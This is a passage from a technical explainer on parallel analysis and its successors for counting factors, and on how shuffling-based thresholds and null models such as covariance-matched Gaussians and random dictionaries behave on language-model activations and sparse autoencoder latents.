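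All the variables are independent under the null model whether parallel analysis uses normal random numbers or shuffled columns, so the choice between them does not affect the main theoretical objection to the method.

### The objection to using one null model throughout

For the first component, independence is the right null model because the researcher wants to know whether there are any factors at all. If the first component exceeds its threshold, the researcher rejects independence. The next hypothesis is that one factor is enough, but Horn's second threshold still comes from tables with no factors. Harshman and Reddon raised this objection in 1983.

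This makes the later thresholds too high once there is a real factor. In Dinno's example, the first four components account for 13.65 of the total variance of 20, leaving 6.35 for the other 16, an average of 0.40 each. In the random tables, the last 16 components average 0.90. The fifth threshold of 1.213 therefore comes from tables with more than twice as much variance left after the first four components.

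The high threshold happens to help here. The Empirical Kaiser Criterion, which corrects for earlier components, would lower the fifth threshold to its minimum of one. It would then keep the fifth component, whose eigenvalue is 1.074, even though Dinno put only four components into the data.

The more common concern is that parallel analysis misses real factors. Lim and Jahng give an example with 100 people and two uncorrelated factors, the first of which has four tests with loadings of 0.4. If the second factor also has four tests, its average eigenvalue falls below the 95th-percentile threshold when their loadings are 0.34 or lower. If it has only three tests, its average eigenvalue is below the threshold even when their loadings are 0.4.

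Correlated factors cause the same problem, because the first component absorbs much of the variance of both. Braeken and van Assen simulated eight tests that measure two factors, with loadings of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.6 between the factors. The first three population eigenvalues are 1.86, 1.10 and 0.84, and only the first two reflect factors. In samples of 100 people, these eigenvalues averaged 1.94, 1.26 and 1.07. Sampling error raised the largest noise eigenvalue almost to the level of the second factor's, so even a well-chosen threshold would often misclassify one of the two.

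### Revised parallel analysis

In 2012, Green and colleagues proposed a revised parallel analysis that updates the null model each time a component passes the threshold.

1. Test the first eigenvalue against random tables with no factors, as Horn did. If it does not exceed the threshold, stop with zero factors. Otherwise, set j, the number of factors found so far, to one.
2. Fit a model with j factors to the real table and calculate the correlation matrix that it implies.
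3. Draw many random tables of n people from a normal distribution with those correlations. Record the eigenvalue in position j + 1 of each table.
4. If the real eigenvalue in that position is above the average or 95th percentile of the random ones, increase j by one and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop with j factors.

In the revised procedure, each random table contains the factors already accepted, so the threshold for the next component reflects the variance those factors explain. Lim and Jahng illustrate the difference with a sample of 100 people and two factors that correlate at 0.5. One factor has eight tests with loadings of 0.8, and the other has four with loadings of 0.5. The original procedure with the 95th percentile missed the second factor, while the revised one found it.

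The next eigenvalue sufficiency test, which André Achim introduced in 2017, follows nearly the same sequence. At every step, the null hypothesis is that the current number of factors is sufficient.

Revised parallel analysis fits a model at each step, which limits the number of factors it can test for. A model with too many factors has more free parameters than the correlation matrix has distinct entries, so the data can't determine it. By the formula in Lim and Jahng, the limit for 20 measured variables is 14 factors. Revised parallel analysis therefore can't test for more factors than there are measured variables, which is a disadvantage for studying superposition. Horn's version can't either.

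### Comparison data

In 2012, Ruscio and Roche introduced the comparison data method, which uses all the eigenvalues together. Goretzko and Ruscio explain how it works in *The comparison data forest* (2023).

1. Generate a large artificial population, 10,000 people by default, with one factor. An algorithm called GenData gives each test the distribution it has in the real table and reproduces the real correlations as closely as one factor allows.
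2. Draw many samples of n people from this population, usually 500, and compute the eigenvalues of each.
3. Measure how far each sample is from the real table. The distance is the square root of the average squared difference between corresponding eigenvalues.
4. Do the same for a population with two factors. Use a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the rankings of two sets of numbers, to decide whether the two-factor distances are smaller.
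5. If they are, compare two factors with three, and so on. Stop when another factor no longer gives a significant improvement.

The method starts from one factor, so it can never conclude that there are none and is unsuitable for testing whether a table has any structure beyond chance. The significance level in step 4 is also not a false-positive rate for factors, because all the distances involve the same real table and drawing more artificial samples can make even a tiny difference significant.

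Ruscio and Roche used a lenient significance level of 0.30. In a later simulation with 372 conditions, Goretzko and Ruscio found that 0.05 worked better. With 2,000 samples per population, it had an overall accuracy of 84.9%, compared with 82.2% for 0.30. They also trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to predict the number of factors from the artificial samples. This method, called comparison data forest, was 86.3% accurate. It tended to overestimate the number of factors, while the original method tended to underestimate it. The two methods agreed on 81.7% of tables, and 96.6% of those shared answers were correct.

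### Horn's version against its successors

Ruscio and Roche found that comparison data outperformed parallel analysis, and Green and colleagues reported advantages for their revision in many conditions. Lim and Jahng's larger comparison favoured Horn's original procedure. The table shows how often seven of the methods found the correct number of factors. The last two columns split the data tables with several factors by whether they also had minor factors.

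| Method | One factor | Several factors | Several, without minor factors | Several, with minor factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horn's procedure, average | 89.3% | 65.1% | 71.7% | 58.4% |
| Horn's procedure, 95th percentile | 94.2% | 63.2% | 66.1% | 60.3% |
| Reduced matrix, 95th percentile | 78.8% | 50.4% | 78.1% | 22.8% |
| Minimum rank factor analysis, average | 92.6% | 52.9% | 53.7% | 52.1% |
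| Revised, full matrix, 95th percentile | 79.4% | 48.7% | 76.7% | 20.7% |
| Revised, reduced matrix, 95th percentile | 73.1% | 45.4% | 74.8% | 15.9% |
| Comparison data | 75.6% | 51.5% | 67.3% | 35.6% |

Revised parallel analysis was more accurate than Horn's version when there were no minor factors, as its theory predicts. When minor factors were present, it chose the right number of factors only about a fifth of the time and kept 1.4 too many on average. Larger samples made this worse. Averaged over tables with and without minor factors, the revised method's accuracy on the full matrix peaked at 53.9% with 300 people and fell to 47.9% with 900, whereas Horn's version kept improving.

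The low accuracy of the revised method depends partly on what counts as a factor. The minor factors do cause correlations, so a method that detects them is correct to reject the hypothesis that the main factors are sufficient. Lim and Jahng scored this as an error because researchers normally want only the main factors. Horn's original procedure sets its thresholds too high after the first component, which the revision corrects. But those high thresholds also hide many of the minor factors, which accounts for some of the original procedure's accuracy.

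The same trade-off applies to neural network activations. Even if the null model includes the known structure, millions of tokens will make a trivial departure from it statistically significant. A researcher therefore needs to measure the size of the departure in addition to computing a p-value.

Correlated factors change the ranking only under certain conditions. When there were no minor factors and the main factors were strongly correlated, the reduced matrix and the revised procedure did better than Horn's, and so did comparison data if the loadings were also high. Lim and Jahng used a 0.30 significance level for comparison data, so the method might have done somewhat better at 0.05, at least with a single factor. Goretzko and Ruscio found that it was accurate for 92.4% of one-factor tables at 0.05 and 85.2% at 0.30, although the number of artificial samples also differed.

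This comparison favors Horn's procedure because every factor had at least four tests. When Braeken and van Assen used correlated factors with three questions each, the procedure did far worse than the Empirical Kaiser Criterion, which Lim and Jahng did not test.

Small samples reduced the accuracy of every method. In tables with several factors and 100 people, Horn's version with the average was the most accurate, at 47.2%. When the answers in such tables were binary, the 95th-percentile version was right only 16.1% of the time. Horn's version with the average was also less accurate when there were six factors (45.7%) than when there were two (83.0%).

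Any method that uses only eigenvalues will make some of these errors, because different factor structures can produce almost the same eigenvalues. Lim and Jahng compare four correlated factors with three uncorrelated factors, each on 12 tests. Calculated from their loadings, the fourth population eigenvalue is about 1.18 with four factors and 0.94 with three, but in samples of 100 people the fourth eigenvalues are indistinguishable. Lim and Jahng therefore recommend treating the parallel analysis result as a starting point and also considering solutions with one factor more and one factor fewer.

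Newer methods use information besides eigenvalues. *A Comparison of Methods for Determining the Number of Factors to Retain* (2025) tested several of them, along with parallel analysis and the next eigenvalue sufficiency test, on simulated binary and ordered-category answers. Two methods were particularly effective, and neither uses random tables as a reference.

One method chooses the number of factors that best predicts new data. The researcher divides the respondents into groups, for example ten, and fits the factor model to all but one group. The model then predicts each answer in the remaining group from the same person's other answers. The researcher repeats this for every group and each number of factors, then keeps the number with the lowest average error. A factor that reflects only chance correlations in the fitted groups will usually make these predictions worse.

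The other method is Bayesian and estimates the number of factors together with the loadings. It allows each question to load on only one factor, which suits questionnaires with separate scales but not tests that draw on several abilities at once.

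## When does shuffling give the wrong threshold, and what does it do on model activations?

Psychologists used parallel analysis for half a century before Dobriban proved that it works when each column is shuffled separately and the table meets certain conditions on its size and contents. Large tables of test scores can meet these conditions, but tables of activations break most of them.

### Why shuffling recovers the noise level

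Dobriban treats the table X as the sum of a signal S, which comes from the factors, and noise N. The size of a matrix here is its largest singular value, written ‖X‖. (If the table is centered and divided by √n, its squared singular values are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix.) Shuffling acts on the two parts separately, so the shuffled table is

X_π = S_π + N_π

The noise values within a column are interchangeable, so N_π has the same distribution as N. The signal changes much more. With a single factor, all the columns of S rise and fall together from row to row, which gives S one large singular value. After shuffling, the columns contain the same numbers but no longer line up, so the variance spreads over many directions. By Dobriban's rough calculation, a signal of strength θ shrinks to

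‖S_π‖ ≈ θ(1/√n + 1/√p)

For 500 people and 300 tests, this is about a tenth of θ. If ‖S_π‖ tends to zero as the table grows, ‖X_π‖ tends to the same limit as ‖N‖. We can therefore estimate the noise level from the shuffled tables, even though we can't observe the noise directly.

Let b be this limit. Dobriban calls the k-th factor perceptible if the k-th singular value of X stays above b by some fixed margin, and imperceptible if it stays below b by a fixed margin. The theorem is that parallel analysis selects every perceptible factor and no imperceptible ones, with probability tending to one.

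Factors very close to the noise level are not covered. In one of Dobriban's simulations, parallel analysis sometimes kept a factor with almost no strength, just as it sometimes finds a factor in a table that has none.

### The conditions

The proof requires the following:

- The number of factors stays fixed as the table grows.
- The rows are independent, and so are the noise values in different columns. The noise can't have very heavy tails.
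- The ratio p/n of columns to rows approaches a positive constant or grows without limit. It must not approach zero.
- Each factor loads on many variables. If f lists the loadings of one factor, (Σf⁴)^(1/4) divided by (Σf²)^(1/2) must tend to zero.
- No factor is too strong. The length of f, (Σf²)^(1/2), must grow more slowly than n^(1/4).

If a factor loads equally on m variables and not at all on the rest, the ratio in the fourth condition is m^(−1/4), which is 1 for one variable and 0.5 for 16. A factor that loads on only one variable occupies a single column of S. Shuffling that column does not change its length, so the full signal remains in the shuffled data and raises the threshold. The condition is not very hard to meet in practice. In simulations with 300 variables, parallel analysis tended to find a factor that loaded on only six of them.

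The condition on p/n matters because a factor adds to the variance of each column, and shuffling preserves that variance. When there are few columns, the shuffled tables therefore overstate the noise. Dobriban simulated tables with 3 and 1,000 columns, each containing one factor that was equally perceptible in both, and parallel analysis found it almost without error only in the wider tables.

The Gemma-2-2B table described earlier has 2,304 columns and 500 million rows, so p/n is about 0.0000046. The table probably also breaks the first condition, because if there are more features than coordinates, the features can fill every dimension and leave no low-rank signal to separate from the noise.

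### Shadowing

The limit on factor strength is needed because shuffling turns a strong factor into strong noise, which can raise the threshold above weaker factors. Dobriban calls this shadowing. By the rough formula above, a factor may be missed if its share of all factors' combined strength is below about 1/√n + 1/√p.

Dobriban tested this with two factors, 500 rows and 300 columns. Parallel analysis found both factors until the stronger was about four times as strong as the weaker. Above a ratio of about six, it consistently found only one. At that ratio, the weaker factor had about 15% of the combined strength, compared with the 10% the formula predicts.

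If the columns are standardized, shadowing leaves the threshold unchanged and instead shrinks the eigenvalues of the weaker factors. The Empirical Kaiser Criterion corrects for this shrinkage.

### Deflation

Dobriban and Owen (2019), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, counter shadowing by subtracting each accepted factor before they test for the next. They also replace the shuffled tables with a formula. Random matrix theory predicts the largest noise eigenvalue from p/n and the variances of the columns, which extends the Marchenko–Pastur edge to columns with unequal variances. In their tests, this was 10 to 15 times faster than shuffling 20 times, and it gives the same answer on every run. The procedure with deflation is:

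1. Compute the variance of each column and the noise edge that these variances imply.
2. If the largest eigenvalue is above the edge, keep the component. Otherwise, stop.
3. Subtract the component from the table and return to step 1 with the remainder.

In simulations with two factors, the formula without deflation began to miss the weaker factor when the stronger one was about five times as strong. With deflation, the method still found both at a ratio of almost 12, but it kept slightly more than two factors on average.

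However, every subtraction lowers the next threshold, so accepting one component can lead to accepting another. Dobriban and Owen applied their methods to genetic data from 1,043 people, with 9,730 variants on one chromosome. Ordinary shuffling kept 212 components and the formula without deflation kept 122. With deflation, the method kept 1,042, the most possible for a centered table with 1,043 rows. A stricter version kept only four, because it accepts a component only if including its estimate would make a reconstruction of the signal more accurate. Four is probably too few, since plots showed clear clusters of people in at least the first eight components.

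Dobriban and Owen think deflation failed mainly because the rows were not independent draws from one distribution. The people came from 51 populations, grouped by region and continent. Tokens are similarly grouped by context and document.

Deflation would probably also accept nearly all 2,304 components on activations, for a simpler reason. When there are very many rows, the noise edge falls almost to the largest column variance. But the largest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix is always at least as large as the largest column variance, and strictly larger if that column correlates with any other. The same is true of the remainder after each subtraction, so the procedure would keep accepting components.

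### Ranks instead of values

In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals*, Jha (2026) proposes replacing each value with its rank within its column, from 1 for the smallest to n for the largest, and then running parallel analysis on the ranks. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the shuffled tables. Ranks are evenly spaced, so a few extreme values can't inflate the threshold.

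Jha tested this on simulated datasets with 2,000 rows. The noise was either normal or followed a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, whose tails are too heavy for Dobriban's proof to apply. The table below gives the share of runs in which each of three methods found the correct number of factors, for data with 400 columns generated from a factor model.

| Loadings | Noise | Factors | Rank version | Ordinary shuffling | Deflation |
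|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | Normal | 12 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All 1 | Normal | 24 | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| All 1 | Heavy-tailed | 12 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| All 1 | Heavy-tailed | 24 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mixture of 1 and 6 | Normal | 12 | 100% | 0% | 92% |
| Mixture of 1 and 6 | Normal | 24 | 0% | 0% | 52% |
| Mixture of 1 and 6 | Heavy-tailed | 12 | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Mixture of 1 and 6 | Heavy-tailed | 24 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

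Ranking solves the problem of heavy tails when the factors are equally strong. When all the loadings were 20 instead of 1, ordinary shuffling did about as well as ranking, because the factors far exceeded even the inflated threshold.

The results for mixed strengths are less consistent. The rank version failed in every run with 24 factors but succeeded in every run when Jha generated the data from a principal component model. Jha expects ranking to reduce shadowing because ranks do not depend directly on signal strength. But ranking can't remove shadowing completely, because every ranked column has the same variance and a strong factor can still account for most of it.

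The rank version and ordinary shuffling differed little on real economic data. Both found seven factors in 116 monthly series on the US economy from 1959 to 2025. When Jha split the data at 2007, the rank version found one more factor than ordinary shuffling in each part. Jha's method assumes continuous noise, so it does not directly suit data with many tied values.

### How the number of tokens sets the threshold

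For a standardized data table with 2,304 columns, the Marchenko–Pastur edge depends only on how many rows the researcher collects. The table below shows the edge for several row counts. Its last column applies each edge as a threshold to an invented set of eigenvalues, where the jth eigenvalue is 277/j, so that they sum to about 2,304.

| Rows | Threshold | Components above it |
|---|---|---|
| 300 prompts, one activation each | 14.2 | 19 |
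| 100,000 tokens | 1.33 | 208 |
| 977,000 contexts | 1.10 | 251 |
| 500 million tokens | 1.004 | 275 |

These counts ignore sampling error in the eigenvalues, which would raise the count for 300 prompts somewhat. Even so, the same model could appear to have about 20 components or more than 200, depending on how much text the researcher ran through it.

With 500 million independent rows, all the noise eigenvalues lie between 0.996 and 1.004. Parallel analysis then uses a threshold of almost exactly one at every position, which makes it effectively the Kaiser criterion. More shuffles would not help, because by Dobriban and Owen's formula the largest noise eigenvalue varies by only about 0.00001 from one random table to the next.

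The usual objection to the Kaiser criterion is that it ignores sampling error. That hardly matters with this many rows, but the rule still gives at best Guttman's lower bound. Parallel analysis would reject a component with an eigenvalue of 0.9 even if the component were real and 500 million rows gave a very precise estimate of its eigenvalue. The method now tests whether a component varies more than an average coordinate, rather than whether it exceeds chance.

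More tokens do not remove shadowing either, because they make only the first term of 1/√n + 1/√p negligible. The second term stays at 0.021. If one factor dominates, a factor with 2.1% of its strength has about 1/2,304 of its variance, because variance is the square of strength. In a standardized table, this corresponds to an eigenvalue of at most about one, so the shadowing limit and the Kaiser threshold are nearly the same in this case.

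A researcher could add a safety margin to the threshold. Dobriban and Owen suggest that in genetic data, a factor less than 5% above the noise level is unlikely to be worth interpreting. Their 5% applies to singular values, so it would raise the eigenvalue threshold for 500 million tokens from 1.004 to about 1.11. This is reasonable, but the margin would be about 25 times the allowance for noise, so the researcher's judgement would determine the cutoff rather than chance.

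### Tokens are not independent observations

If the training text consists of 512-token contexts, 500 million tokens make up about 977,000 contexts. Counting each context as one row raises the threshold from 1.004 to 1.10, and would be correct if all the tokens in a context had the same activation. The right number of rows is probably between the number of contexts and the number of tokens, although it could be lower than the number of contexts if many of them come from the same documents.

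This uncertainty matters much more in smaller samples. For instance, 100,000 tokens form only about 195 contexts. The threshold is 1.33 if each token counts as a row and 19.7 if each context does.

There is good evidence that the dependence is strong. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found in *Priors in Time* that a weighted sum of the activations at the preceding 500 tokens explained up to 80% of an activation's variance. Some of this would occur without any dependence, because 500 random directions in 2,304 dimensions would capture about 22% of a random vector's variance. They also found that the correlations between tokens change with position, and that the activations occupy more dimensions later in the text. The rows are therefore neither independent nor identically distributed.

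Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured how similar activations are at different distances in the text by standardizing them and averaging the dot product between pairs of tokens a given number of positions apart. In five language models, including Gemma 2 2B, the sum of these correlations was larger in deeper layers. Some correlation remained after they shuffled the tokens within each sequence, because each sequence has its own average activation. The dependence therefore comes partly from the order of the tokens and partly from the sequence as a whole.

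It also matters whether the dependence is in the signal or in the noise. Dobriban's basic argument requires only that the noise values be interchangeable and that shuffling destroy the signal, so a feature for the topic of a text could stay active for hundreds of tokens without violating these requirements. When Cagnetta and Acevedo removed the contribution of every active SAE latent in a deep layer of Gemma 2 2B, the correlations fell by 59% on one collection of text and 68% on another. The remaining correlations were in the part of the activations that the SAE did not reconstruct. That part may contain features the SAE missed, so it isn't necessarily noise, but a researcher can't assume that the noise is independent. They measured this during long runs of unusually persistent latents, so the percentages may be different in ordinary text.

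### Shuffling whole contexts

The researcher can preserve the dependence by shuffling blocks instead of single values. They rearrange the contexts separately for each column but keep the 512 values within each context in order. A row of the shuffled table might combine the first coordinate of the tenth token in one context with the second coordinate of the tenth token in another. Each column keeps its correlations over time, while most correlations between columns disappear. Dobriban mentions that Zhou, Marron and Wright used a block version of parallel analysis on genetic data.

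Block shuffling does not destroy correlations due to position, because the tenth token of each context stays in tenth place. If activations at some position have an unusual average, that average remains in the same rows of every column, so the columns stay correlated. Dobriban gives an extreme example of the same problem, a signal with the same value in every cell, which no shuffle can change. Block shuffling therefore tests for structure beyond the effect of position. Researchers can instead remove that effect by first subtracting the average activation at each position.

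Unlike a full shuffle, shuffling each column only within contexts preserves each coordinate's average in each context, so it keeps any correlation between columns that comes from differences between texts. Topic would then be part of the null model. If a component exceeded the threshold from a full shuffle but not the one from a shuffle within contexts, that would suggest it mostly reflects differences between texts.

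Dobriban also suggests applying a Fourier transform to time series, because it makes the noise in a stationary series approximately independent. A series is stationary if its statistical properties do not change over time. Lubana and colleagues found that activations are not stationary, so this approach is unlikely to work well on them.

### The answer depends on the axes

Suppose two standardized columns, x and y, have a correlation of 0.8. The eigenvalues of their correlation matrix are 1.8 and 0.2, and with enough rows parallel analysis keeps the first component. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees leaves the data points in the same places relative to one another, but the new columns, (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, are uncorrelated and have variances of 1.8 and 0.2. If the researcher standardizes these columns, both eigenvalues are one and parallel analysis keeps no components.

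The same thing happens with 2,304 columns. Rotating the activations to their principal components makes the columns uncorrelated, so shuffling has no correlation to remove. Nothing passes even without standardizing, because the largest column variance then equals the largest eigenvalue.

At the other extreme, there is always a rotation that gives all the columns the same variance. With 500 million independent rows, the threshold is then just above the average eigenvalue. In the invented example, that threshold keeps 275 components. The researcher could therefore get either 0 or 275 components from the same activations, depending on the axes.

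This matters little for test scores, because each test is a meaningful variable with its own error. Rotating the columns would produce mixtures such as arithmetic minus vocabulary, and there is little reason to expect their errors to be independent.

There is much less reason to treat the coordinates of the residual stream as the right columns because, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out, the model could use different coordinates and behave identically. Independent noise in each original coordinate is therefore an arbitrary null model. But rotating the axes does not change the correlations between tokens that Cagnetta and Acevedo measured, because rotation preserves dot products.

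### Outlier coordinates

Training often leaves a few coordinates with unusually large values, although the model could work in other coordinates. *BERT Busters* (2021) reports a small number of these outlier dimensions in six language models of the BERT family. Disabling them changed less than 0.0001% of the parameters but significantly damaged performance. Four other models, including GPT-2, also had outlier dimensions, though the damage from disabling them varied.

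At least some of these dimensions contain real information. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) links them in BERT and RoBERTa to how often each token occurs in the training data. The outliers are also tied to particular axes, so rotating a model can remove them. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) cites a method called QuaRot that does this for language models.

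In an unstandardized table, an outlier coordinate acts like a factor that loads on one variable. Shuffling doesn't reduce the coordinate's variance, so the first threshold is at least as large as that variance. If the coordinate has 500 times the average variance, a component with 400 times the average fails. Standardizing the columns prevents this, but it also gives nearly constant coordinates the same weight as all the others.

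### The first token

A stronger source of shadowing is the first token of a text. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, studied six models, including Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. In the middle layers, the length of the activation at a special token that marks the beginning of the text grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. They proved that this forces the activations of the text towards a single dominant direction. Let M be the squared length of the first activation and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest singular value σ₁ of the table for that text satisfies

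σ₁² ≥ M + αR

where α is between zero and one and measures how closely the other activations align with the first. In a context of 512 tokens, suppose that the first activation has a length of 1,000 and the others have a length of one. Then M is 1,000,000 and R is only 511, so one direction accounts for at least 99.9% of the total, even if α is zero.

An intervention supports this explanation. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B. That token's activation then stayed at most about twice as long as the others, and the activations no longer collapsed towards one direction.

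*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the first activation is nearly the same for every text, so pooling many contexts does not reduce the effect. In the example, the difference between first tokens and all other tokens would account for about 99.95% of the variance in the pooled table, even after centering. If this difference affected all 2,304 coordinates equally and the researcher standardized them, the first eigenvalue would be about 2,303. The other eigenvalues would add up to only about 1.2, so at most one of them could exceed the threshold, and parallel analysis would detect almost nothing besides the difference between first tokens and other tokens.

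In practice, the extreme values are often concentrated in a few coordinates. Standardizing then mostly limits their effect to the eigenvalues from those coordinates. Without standardizing, they would raise the threshold for all the other coordinates too.

The simplest solution is to leave out the first token of each context, but this handles only outliers the researcher already knows about. One way to look for others is to compute the kurtosis of each column, a measure of how heavy its tails are. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) computes kurtosis across the coordinates of a single token, where a value well above the 3 of a normal distribution suggests that a few coordinates dominate. For shuffling, the relevant kurtosis is that of a single coordinate across many tokens, which would be about 510 for each column in the example.

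Jha's ranks would help here without the researcher having to identify the outliers. First tokens would still have the highest or lowest ranks in every column, but could no longer be 1,000 times as far from the middle as everything else. In the example, the eigenvalue due to first tokens would fall from about 2,303 to about 14, leaving plenty of variance for other components. But ranking also depends on the choice of axes, and with 500 million tokens its threshold would still be almost exactly one.

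## Which random reference fits a learned dictionary?

Parallel analysis compares eigenvalues, which depend only on the covariance of the activations. A sparse autoencoder relies on sparsity, which covariance does not measure, so testing its latents requires a different statistic and usually a different random reference.

### Why eigenvalues can't certify latents

Even if all 2,304 eigenvalues for Gemma-2-2B exceeded their thresholds, this would not be evidence for any particular one of the 73,728 latents. The accepted components would span the whole space, which contains every direction, including random ones.

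Running parallel analysis on the latent values instead, a table with 73,728 columns, would only test whether latents tend to be active together. It would find no factors if an SAE perfectly recovered a set of independent features, because the latents would be uncorrelated, but it would find many factors in a poor SAE with many near-duplicate latents.

Eigenvalues can miss features even in two dimensions. Take the earlier example of three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Their directions are

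d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Suppose that each feature is active on 10% of tokens, independently of the others and always with a value of 1. Each feature then has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the covariance matrix of the activations has these entries:

- variance along the horizontal axis: 0.09 × (1 + ¼ + ¼) = 0.135
- variance along the vertical axis: 0.09 × (0 + ¾ + ¾) = 0.135
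- covariance between the axes: 0.09 × (0 − √3/4 + √3/4) = 0.

A round Gaussian cloud with a variance of 0.135 in every direction has the same covariance matrix as these activations, so no eigenvalue test can tell the two apart. They look different in a scatter plot, though. About 73% of the activations are at the origin, 24% are at the three corners of a triangle, and the other 3% are opposite the corners, where two features are active at once.

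Other statistics do show the difference. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) is zero for a Gaussian and positive for heavier tails. For these activations it is 2.56 along every line in the plane, so it shows that the data are not Gaussian but not where the features are. Skewness, a measure of asymmetry, does locate them, because it is 1.09 along each feature direction, zero at right angles to it and −1.09 in the opposite direction. Even in this simple case, rejecting a random reference and identifying a feature can require different statistics.

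### Six null models

Each of the null models in this table suits a different claim.

| Null model | What it keeps | What it destroys | Claim that it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | The size of the table | Everything else | The activations are not pure noise |
| Shuffled columns | The distribution of each coordinate | All relationships between coordinates | The coordinates are related |
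| Covariance-matched Gaussian | The mean and covariance of the activations | All other structure, including sparsity | The activations have structure beyond their covariance |
| Randomized network | The architecture and the text | Everything the network learned | Training produced the structure |
| Random dictionary | The activations, the number of latents and their sparsity | The learned directions | The learned directions are better than arbitrary ones |
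| Shuffled labels | The activations and the latents | The link between the latents and a concept | The latents carry information about that concept |

A latent can pass a test against one random reference and fail against another. In a randomized network, every occurrence of the word "the" still starts from the same vector, so an SAE may well learn a latent for it. This latent would reflect a real regularity that a covariance-matched Gaussian lacks, but it would not be evidence of anything the network learned, because an untrained network has the same regularity.

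A random dictionary needs about the same sparsity as the learned one, because a longer list of active latents carries more information. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares an SAE with 131,072 latents to a control with the same number of random encoder directions. The control uses a single threshold, chosen so that an average of 122.6 latents are active per symbol token, compared with 127.8 in the SAE. This separates the contribution of the learned features from the effects of sparsity and of giving rare latents extra weight.

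The random directions can also reflect how the activations vary. Korznikov and colleagues, who compare trained SAEs with partly random ones, draw directions either uniformly or from a Gaussian with the covariance of 100,000 activations. The Gaussian version should be harder to beat because more of its directions point where the activations vary most.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper about statistical testing, also lists random rotations of the activations among its null models. If the researcher keeps the trained SAE fixed, rotating the activations is equivalent to rotating the dictionary, which preserves the angles between latents. If the researcher instead trains a new SAE on the rotated activations, the null model is useless, because the new SAE can learn a rotated copy of the same dictionary with exactly the same loss.

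*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used a form of label shuffling. It studied families of concepts, such as fruit (apple, banana, pear), and developed a theory that predicts when representing the general concept is more efficient for an SAE than representing each member separately. It compared this prediction with the decoder directions of SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small open model, then repeated the comparison after replacing the members of each family with words from other families. In layer 11, the real families gave a partial correlation of −0.914 with the prediction. None of 500 random regroupings matched this, so p = 1/501 (about 0.002).

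Zhang and colleagues chose their statistic on one set of families and tested it on another, so they could not pick whichever statistic happened to beat the null model. A different statistic for the same layer did not beat it (p = 0.108). The random groups did not match the real ones in word frequency or spelling similarity, and these differences could still explain part of the result.

### The covariance-matched Gaussian

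To generate this reference, a researcher estimates the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the activations and finds a matrix L for which LLᵀ = Σ, usually by Cholesky decomposition. Each random activation is then

x̃ = μ + Lg

where g is a list of 2,304 independent standard normal numbers. The covariance of Lg is LLᵀ, which equals Σ. For example, if two coordinates have variances of one and a correlation of 0.8, the rows of L are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). If g is (0.5, −1) and the mean is zero, the random activation is (0.5, −0.2).

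Using Gaussian data with the same covariance as the activations removes one of the main problems with shuffling, its dependence on the choice of axes. Rotating the activations rotates the Gaussian data in the same way, so a rotation can't change the result of a comparison from 275 components to none. But eigenvalues can't serve as the test statistic, because the real and random data have the same ones by construction.

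Neuroscientists have used similar references for recordings of many neurons. Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham (2017), in *Structure in Neural Population Recordings*, argued that an apparent pattern in neurons' joint activity may be an expected by-product of simpler features, such as correlations across times, neurons and experimental conditions. They generated random recordings that preserve these features but are otherwise as unstructured as possible, and used them to re-examine two published findings about the prefrontal and motor cortices. If we fix only the mean and covariance, the least structured distribution is a Gaussian. For language models, preserving correlations across times would also mean matching correlations between nearby tokens, which the simple recipe above ignores.

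Whether the Gaussian reference behaves differently from real data depends on the method under test. *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022) compares networks trained on non-Gaussian inputs with networks trained on a "Gaussian clone" that has the same covariance. The comparison rules out covariance as the reason units come to respond to small patches of the input. But *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders* (2022) reports that shallow autoencoders without a sparsity rule learn the same way when images are replaced with Gaussian vectors of the same mean and covariance. A low reconstruction error from such an autoencoder is therefore not evidence of structure beyond the covariance.

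### Sparsity at equal reconstruction

For SAEs, the obvious comparison is to train one on the real activations and another of the same size on the Gaussian data. If the activations are sparse combinations of features, the SAE trained on them should need fewer active latents to reach the same explained variance.

This comparison is necessary because sparse codes work surprisingly well on Gaussian noise. A dictionary for an isotropic Gaussian in 2,304 dimensions can have two latents per coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative. Keeping the 160 largest values for each token then preserves about 35% of the variance, even though the data contain no features. A fixed set of 160 coordinates would preserve only 7%, so the gain comes from choosing different latents for each token.

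Covariance helps even more. With the invented eigenvalues used earlier, where the jth is 277/j, the first 160 principal components account for 68% of the variance. A code that chose the best 160 values for each token would do better. Korznikov and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the largest latent values across a whole batch of tokens, and it reached an explained variance of 0.85 with an average of 160 active latents. That result would be impressive if the same number of active latents could reach only 0.70 on Gaussian data with the same covariance, but not if they could reach 0.84.

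### Non-Gaussianity

A researcher can also test each latent's direction by projecting the activations onto it and measuring the excess kurtosis. This requires no simulation, because every projection of a Gaussian is Gaussian and has an excess kurtosis of zero. With a million independent tokens, the sampling error is about 0.005.

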